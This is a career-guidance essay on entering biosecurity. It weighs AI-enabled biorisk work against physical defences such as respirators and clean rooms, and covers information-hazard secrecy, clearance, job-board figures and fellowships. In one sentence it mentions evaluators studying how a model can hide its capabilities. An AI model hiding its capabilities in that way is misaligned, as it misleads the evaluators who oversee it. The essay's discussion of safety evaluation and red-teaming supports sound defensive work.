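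### AIxBio or physical defences

Most biosecurity training programmes have steered people towards AIxBio. Abbey Chaver, who funds training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, found a handful of AIxBio programmes but very little on the grantmaker's four pillars: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them, early detection, and rapid medical treatments. Chaver asked for more programmes on the pillars, partly because defensive work is harder to misuse. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 post by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, says fellowships have steered talent into AIxBio.

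The gap has started to close. Pivotal, which runs research fellowships in London, held its first biodefence fellowship from August to October 2026. The nine-week programme covered detection and safer buildings as well as AIxBio. Perhaps fewer than 30 people work specifically on these defences, so even one cohort of 20 could make a noticeable difference.

Bakerlee's list of ten projects that need someone to lead them has a similar emphasis. Two are AIxBio. In one, a permanent team would keep testing whether DNA and AI companies can stop a determined attacker, which almost nobody does full-time. In the other, a team would show senior officials what current models can do in biology, without exaggerating it, and update the demonstrations as models improve. Five are physical preparation: stockpiles of masks and food, home-made clean rooms and respirators, and cheap sensors to check that they work.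 The other three cover publicity, recruitment and policy on mirror bacteria.

Bakerlee's list doesn't show that AIxBio deserves a fifth of the effort, because Bakerlee didn't rank the projects and left out several that other people were already working on. Cotra, Snyder-Beattie, Chaver and Bakerlee all worked for the same grantmaker when they gave their advice, so their agreement mostly reflects one organisation's strategy. But that grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of biosecurity work, so a job seeker should care what it wants to pay for.

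The best argument for physical defences is that AIxBio safeguards may not last. Openly available models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail companies' own models by only months. If that continues, controls on access will mainly delay attackers, while respirators will keep working after those controls have failed. Bakerlee also thinks most prevention, including limits on what AI gives attackers and on who can buy dangerous DNA, is more likely to fall short than stockpiling. Bakerlee makes an exception for stopping anyone from making mirror bacteria.

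But prevention is worth more when it succeeds, as Bakerlee accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prevention project has a 10% chance of stopping an attack and a stockpile has a 50% chance of keeping society running after one. Someone who cares only about extinction should build the stockpile. But a pandemic that society survives could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and stopping the attack would save nearly all of them. The delay from access controls is also valuable if other people use it to stockpile masks.

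Some evidence suggests that prevention can work. Teran describes a US bill proposed this year as the first serious bipartisan attempt to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. OpenAI also fixed a model before release because of SecureBio's tests, though that kind of fix can't help with a model that anyone can download.

Physical defences also have technical problems. For mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and air, Bakerlee wants home-made clean rooms that cut particles by a factor of 1,000. Preliminary tests with tape and towels achieved a factor of about 30. Even 1,000 may be too little. If a single particle can kill, and a household wants its risk below about 1%, a factor of 1,000 is enough only if each person would inhale no more than about ten infectious particles from unfiltered outside air over the whole period. Bakerlee replies that outdoor concentrations would probably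 be low, that one bacterium may not be enough to infect someone, and that the aim is to keep people alive for a year or a few years while others develop something better. All of this is uncertain, and the rooms also need electricity to run their fans.

Physical defences look like the better choice for someone with no advantage in either, mainly because so few people work on them and they don't depend on AI companies behaving well. The difference isn't large enough to outweigh a strong fit with AIxBio.

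### Which skills carry over

A specialist in AIxBio takes the risk that the field shrinks, or that AI turns out to help attackers less than people fear. How much this matters depends on the job.

Evaluation skills carry over well to other AI safety work. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, offers a research stream with SecureBio that covers both biological and cyber misuse. According to MATS's *SecureBio AI*, people who want to work on threat models need a sceptical mindset, a liking for case studies and clear writing, and people who want to work on evaluations may study how a model can hide its capabilities. All of this is just as useful for testing whether a model can hack a power station.

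Policy skills carry over too. At its first meeting, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Someone who has spent two years working out who should be allowed to use a biological AI tool has already dealt with most of the same questions about a hacking tool. 80,000 Hours recommends policy and communications to people who are unsure about biosecurity because the same job often covers several problems. A security clearance is useful for all of them.

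Detailed biological knowledge carries over much less. An expert on the standards for DNA screening software or on benchtop DNA machines has knowledge that a few employers value highly but that is of little use elsewhere in AI policy. A virologist who writes test questions for chatbots can go back to virology, but probably with fewer publications than colleagues who stayed. People in physical defences gain experience in manufacturing, procurement or air filtration, which is worth something to thousands of ordinary companies but very little to an AI policy institute.

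A cautious person can therefore enter AIxBio through evaluation or general AI policy and leave the narrowest subjects to people who are already sure of their choice. But those subjects are often the most neglected, so the cautious person may end up working where they are less needed.

### An engineer, a biologist and an operations manager

A machine-learning engineer should probably stay in AI safety, or take an AIxBio job that also covers other kinds of misuse. Cotra's advice was partly for people who like technical problems but aren't a good fit for machine-learning research, which is nearly the opposite of this engineer. An engineer who still wants to work on biology could help protect biological data and large biological models, which MATS lists among the priorities of Toby Webster's stream at Sentinel Bio. Most of that is security work that would be useful elsewhere.

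Detection is a less obvious option. SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in its samples, which generates about 50 billion pairs of sequence fragments a week. According to MATS's *Evan Fields*, running even a medium-sized AI model once on every fragment could be extremely expensive. Fields, who works at SecureBio, isn't aware of any serious study of which AI tools would be worth the cost. An engineer could do that study without giving up machine learning, and it would also help against natural outbreaks.

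The case for AIxBio is strongest for biologists with PhDs, especially virologists who write well. The field needs people who can judge whether a chatbot's advice would work and who can design realistic laboratory tasks for evaluations with trained participants. The AIxBio fellowships are a low-commitment way to try the work. According to *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*, anyone over 18 can apply, including people from the life sciences and public health.

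But the PhD is less of an advantage than it seems, because Bakerlee thinks a lack of technical credentials rarely holds projects back. Only about ten people work full-time on mirror bacteria policy, and Bakerlee thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on it in their own country within months. This work would suit a microbial ecologist better than writing virology questions. It would also suit a biologist who shares the doubts in Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, where experienced practitioners argue that other obstacles do more to keep bioweapons rare.

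For an operations generalist, physical defences are the clear choice within biosecurity. 80,000 Hours thinks biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operations staff than AI safety does, because much of the work is manufacturing, logistics and getting products through regulation. The tasks include choosing a respirator, finding a factory, renting warehouses and planning deliveries, none of which requires a biology degree. Policy institutes and testing groups also employ operations staff, but fewer of them and mostly to support researchers. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people moving into biosecurity who don't yet have a project, and has noticed that people with good proposals often wait too long to ask for money.

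It is harder to say whether this person should leave AI safety to do it. AI safety organisations also struggle to find experienced operations managers, and losing one may delay hiring several researchers. Someone in a junior or easily filled post can follow Cotra's advice with few worries, but a person who runs operations at a growing AI safety group should first find out who would replace them.

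## Secrecy, credentials and the first job

Getting into AIxBio is harder than getting into much of AI safety, because researchers keep part of what they know secret and employers mostly want people with experience.

### What people in the field can't publish

Almost everyone in biosecurity agrees on keeping recipes for weapons private, but they agree much less about other information hazards. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the differing views of 11 experts, all at least mid-career. One worries about even drawing attention to a threat, and points out that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was itself a closely guarded secret. Another thinks that stories of superweapons built in a garage attract attackers, and that an honest account of the cost, the delays and the risk of getting caught would deter them.

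After scientists synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, a third expert chose to publicise the resulting threat because governments could act on it but weren't paying enough attention. The expert reasoned that anyone able to exploit such an advance can already read the scientific literature, and that anyone less skilled couldn't do much with the idea. The second point gets weaker as AI models get better at helping less skilled people.

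Funding also affects what a researcher may publish. Someone on a US government contract who discovers a new vulnerability may have to classify it, even if they thought of it without seeing any secret documents. An academic who makes the same discovery isn't bound by those rules, but often has no safe way to report it to an official who could fix the problem. In either case, the finding may never become a paper that a future employer can read.

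Sensitive work can still lead to a publication. The Microsoft study of altered toxins and DNA screening appeared in *Science*. But Moulange told 80,000 Hours that he expected follow-up work on more complicated and dangerous things, perhaps including viruses that spread between people, and that he expected some of it to be classified. The people who do that work may have much less they can show employers.

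Disclosure can be partial. One expert gives national security officials detailed facts, gives other biosecurity specialists a more general account that highlights the risks, and may not mention misuse to the public at all. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, covers a similar idea for AI training data, which would restrict only the most dangerous material.

Partial disclosure can also cause problems. DNA companies have to judge whether an order could be turned into a weapon, but according to one expert, the government tells them about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. A customer could therefore order a sequence that officials know to be harmful, and the company's screener might not recognise it. Anyone who takes a screening job has to accept that their list may be incomplete.

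### Learning a job that nobody will describe

When one expert started in biosecurity, it was surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because nobody would spell it out. Another said that people can't set priorities without a detailed picture of what their job is for, and that this is worse for people one or two levels down, who find it very demoralising. The same expert thinks a small number of people have used worries about information hazards to gain a lot of power. Where this expert could check those people's reasoning, it contained too many mistakes to justify that much trust, and junior employees usually can't check it at all.

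Even Moulange can't always tell what others know. He wanted AI companies to publish what they learn about attempts to misuse their models for chemical weapons, as they already do for hacking, but conceded that they might be sharing that information with people other than him.

Some of the secrecy serves diplomacy rather than safety. One expert explained that officials often avoid accusing a country of having a weapons programme because they want to work with that country later. A newcomer told that a subject is off limits may have no way of knowing whether the reason is safety, diplomacy or habit.

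People without a security clearance also can't judge how strong the classified evidence is, even when they can quote public statements about it. Moulange, for example, cites Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who told a US Senate committee in open session that the classified record contains evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Second Thoughts argues that the people who understand the risks best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and don't write about them publicly. It says advocacy and policy groups write about them instead, and have incentives to emphasise worst cases. If that is right, a job seeker who reads everything public will still get a skewed picture of the risks.

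The same uncertainty affects the choice of employer. Franz and Alexanian interviewed an expert who wants more people to go into law enforcement, intelligence and defence to stop attackers directly. The expert admits that outsiders can't really tell how well this work succeeds, because security services often don't announce their successes. Anyone who takes this advice therefore has to rely largely on trust that the work is effective, and will probably lose touch with colleagues at nonprofits in the field.

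### Clearance and citizenship

DSIT, the British science ministry, is setting up a nonprofit that will use AI, government data and classified information about threats to build defences, such as faster ways to design vaccines and treatments. DSIT's job advert, *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, offers £81,000 to £117,800 to the person who will build it. Candidates needn't be scientists, but they must have founded or set up an organisation before and have Security Check clearance when they apply. DSIT strongly prefers people who hold or could get Developed Vetting, a higher level. People in Britain can't apply for vetting without an employer to sponsor them, so a requirement like this favours those who already work in or near government.

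The lab will hire its first scientists and engineers later, and some of those posts may suit younger people. But the deputy director has to negotiate agreements across government on what the lab may release, so staff probably won't decide for themselves what to publish.

Citizenship matters too. 80,000 Hours advises people to look for security-related jobs in their country of origin or citizenship, since governments may trust foreign nationals less. It also thinks the United States is probably the most influential country in biosecurity, so someone from a small country may have to choose between the most influential government and the one most likely to employ them. Foreigners can instead work at policy institutes and testing groups, though they may still be unable to see the classified evidence.

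### Did caution keep recruits away?

A common complaint on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is that this caution has left biosecurity short of people. Organisers who feared spreading dangerous ideas built few routes into work on the worst cases, and potential recruits never heard a convincing account of the danger. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe conversations in which someone objects that a subject is an information hazard, and the discussion stops without an explanation because the reasons might be hazardous too. They warn that people may then take the discussion somewhere with no rules.

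*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* applies the point to stockpiles. Powered respirators at $500 each for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion and last only about five years. Spending on that scale is hard to justify without describing the threat. The $10 rubber respirators that Snyder-Beattie favours would cost $800 million for the same number of people, so the case for buying them depends much less on secret evidence.

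The experience of one of the anonymous experts gives the complaint some support. The expert had met many early-career researchers outside effective altruism who worried that their own work could be misused. They were delighted to find someone working on the problem. Some hadn't known that anyone was, and others couldn't get into the field because they didn't know the right people.

Secrecy is probably only part of the reason people choose AI safety over biosecurity. AI safety also offers better pay, higher status and a technology that changes every month, and its organisers spent years building student groups and training programmes. Nobody has measured how many people each of these factors drew away from biosecurity.

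Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving suggests a sensible compromise: recruit openly for defensive work, but take more care over red-teaming, which means looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. Physical defences clearly count as defensive work. AIxBio is harder to classify because evaluations and safeguard tests involve a lot of red-teaming. Chaver says people who want to do red-teaming, or encourage others to, can check with Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team first. This is reasonable advice, but it gives the field's largest funder a say in who hears about what.

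Newcomers at least now have written guidance on discussing hazardous information. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) offer norms for people taking an introductory course, and admit that they too sometimes feel fear and uncertainty about the subject.

### The 287 jobs

rjain, a Stanford undergraduate in human biology who has worked on biosecurity policy, thinks the field misleads young people about their chances. Courses and short projects are plentiful, but the next step, a full-time job, is much harder. Small nonprofits are too busy to train beginners and would rather redirect someone who has already spent ten years in Congress, a laboratory or a technology company. Students hear that they don't need another degree, then notice that the people in senior posts have one. In rjain's view, if the most reliable route is five years on a PhD or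 three years working in Congress, advisers should say so.

Staff at the 80,000 Hours job board replied that they had posted 287 biosecurity roles in 2025. The table groups these by the lowest experience level in each role's tag.

| Lowest level in the tag | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 44 | 15% |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 100 | 35% |
| Mid-career (5–9 years) | 93 | 32% |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 | 14% |
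| Several levels, not broken down | 10 | 3% |

On this count, 144 roles, half the total, were open to people with less than five years' experience, which is better than rjain's account implies. But 31 of those were also tagged for people with five to nine years, leaving 113 aimed only at people with less than five.

The tags describe what employers asked for and don't show who got the job. A junior post that attracts several applicants with PhDs may well go to one of them. rjain found that many of the entry-level and junior listings were part-time projects or forms for registering interest. Others, though tagged as junior, were also open to senior candidates or required a master's degree or PhD. On the day of writing, rjain doubted that more than five to ten of the entry-level listings were realistic for a young person without a PhD. That estimate is based on one student's search in the United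 States and other Western countries, and on friends' experiences.

The figures also cover all of biosecurity and include only jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to post. They can't show how many junior jobs there are in AIxBio, which probably makes up a small fraction of the total.

The best way to settle the argument would be to ask employers how much experience their last few junior recruits had. Until someone does, rjain's pessimism seems closer to the truth for new graduates, while the job board's numbers seem more encouraging for people with two or three years of relevant work. SecureBio, for example, has hired mostly senior people, but it advertised a post for a bioinformatics engineer that required two years' experience and no further degree.

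Some people have contributed to biosecurity policy without a PhD. 80,000 Hours cites Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, who had no PhDs when their research went into the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of proposals that helped influence the Biden administration's priorities. It doesn't think scientists need a PhD, but suggests that a useful sign of ability is whether they could get into one of the top 30 or so doctoral programmes in their subject. People who meet that standard could skip the five years of study, though they would still have passed much of the same selection.

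### Fellowships and grants

Fellowships are the usual way for people without experience to get some. ERA, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge, started one in AIxBio with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's announcement offered eight weeks of full-time research with a mentor, while *AIxBio Research Fellowship* lists a ten-week version. The salary is equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £6,500 for ten weeks, and fellows also get housing, meals and help with visas. The only formal entry requirement is a minimum age of 18.

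MATS pays more, with a stipend of $6,400 a month for a biosecurity track that runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London (MATS, *Research Fellow*, 2026). That comes to about $17,700, and MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and a research budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 a month for technical participants. Projects range from evaluations and DNA screening to respirators and shelters. Applications closed in September.

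SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors, has added a biosecurity track. Joining it is a smaller step than moving to Cambridge or Berkeley, but its value depends heavily on the mentor. Mentors' time is also the main limit on how many people such programmes can take.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the most direct route into American policy. It places funded fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, where they do policy work instead of a research project. It has a junior track for think tanks, but for Congress and the agencies it strongly prefers people with a graduate degree or several years' experience. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship requires a master's degree or doctorate, a current place on a doctoral programme, or three years' work in a related field.

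It is hard to compare how often these programmes lead to jobs. MATS reports that over 80% of fellows who apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months get one. This is useful because a year's research is much better evidence of ability than 12 weeks' work, but the figure leaves out fellows who didn't apply, and an extension isn't a job. ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for feeding people after global catastrophes, counts four former volunteers who moved into paid biosecurity work, but doesn't give the total number of volunteers. Applicants can learn more by asking each programme what its last cohort is doing now.

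People who already have a career may do better with a grant than with a fellowship, which may mean giving up a job for ten weeks with no promise of another. A grant can pay for study or a period of independent work. Coefficient Giving expected to award more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, and its career-transition grants don't require a project. But a grant doesn't come with a mentor or colleagues, who may be more useful than the money to somebody new to such a secretive field.

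Whichever route they take, newcomers should try to produce work they can show. An engineer who joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection project, thought years of public writing had helped a lot because people already knew what to expect. A side project on air filtration had helped much less. Fellows who can choose their project should pick one whose results they can publish, unless they already have a good public record.

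### Richard Moulange's path

Moulange earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Cambridge, then started a PhD there on machine learning in medicine, especially cancer genomics. *Richard Moulange*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also lists him as president of a university society that connects young researchers with policymakers. So he had technical training, some contact with biology and an interest in policy before he specialised in AIxBio.

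In 2023 Richard Moulange became a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, where he was the only fellow working on biology. According to *Richard Moulange*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, he co-authored two papers there, one on the risks and benefits of open-source AI and the other on governing biological design tools. The papers gave employers something to read on a subject that policy institutes were starting to worry about.

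He worked for CLTR as a contractor and then joined as its AI–Biosecurity Fellow. A later FAS profile lists him as Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow while still a PhD candidate, and also lists a stint as a research manager at ERA. He finished the doctorate and became CLTR's AI–biosecurity policy manager. According to Wiblin, he has gone on secondment to the UK government since January 2026.

He got in without a finished PhD, but he was well into one at a leading university, unlike a typical new graduate, so his example supports neither side of the argument about credentials. It does suggest that people can avoid rjain's choice between five years of study and a string of short projects by doing the projects during a PhD. This also reduces the risk of spending five years preparing for a field that may look completely different by 2032. SecureBio's head of AI research, who mentors for MATS, took a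 more conventional route, completing a virology PhD and working on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light before moving to AI evaluations.

Moulange thinks being the only fellow in biology worked out well for his career, perhaps just because it was rare. It is much less rare now. 80,000 Hours recommends eight fellowships for people entering biosecurity, at least two of them specifically in AIxBio. If together they trained 60 people a year (an invented figure), that would be more than a third of the roughly 160 people who work full-time on the worst biological risks, and jobs would have to grow very quickly to absorb them all. Jobs are growing, as SecureBio's expansion and the new British lab show, but many of the new posts need senior people.

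An interest in both AI and biology is therefore no longer enough to stand out. Moulange now says the field most needs people with a strong security mindset, who look at a safeguard and ask how they would break it. He is especially keen to hear from people who have worked in intelligence, which is experience a student can't easily get, though a student can practise the mindset. CLTR still relies heavily on contractors, and James Smith, who works on mirror bacteria, started there as one. Someone without a government background could probably come closest to Moulange's position in 2023 by choosing a narrow subject that almost nobody has taken up, such as the security of benchtop DNA machines, and publishing a paper on it before other fellows start working on it.
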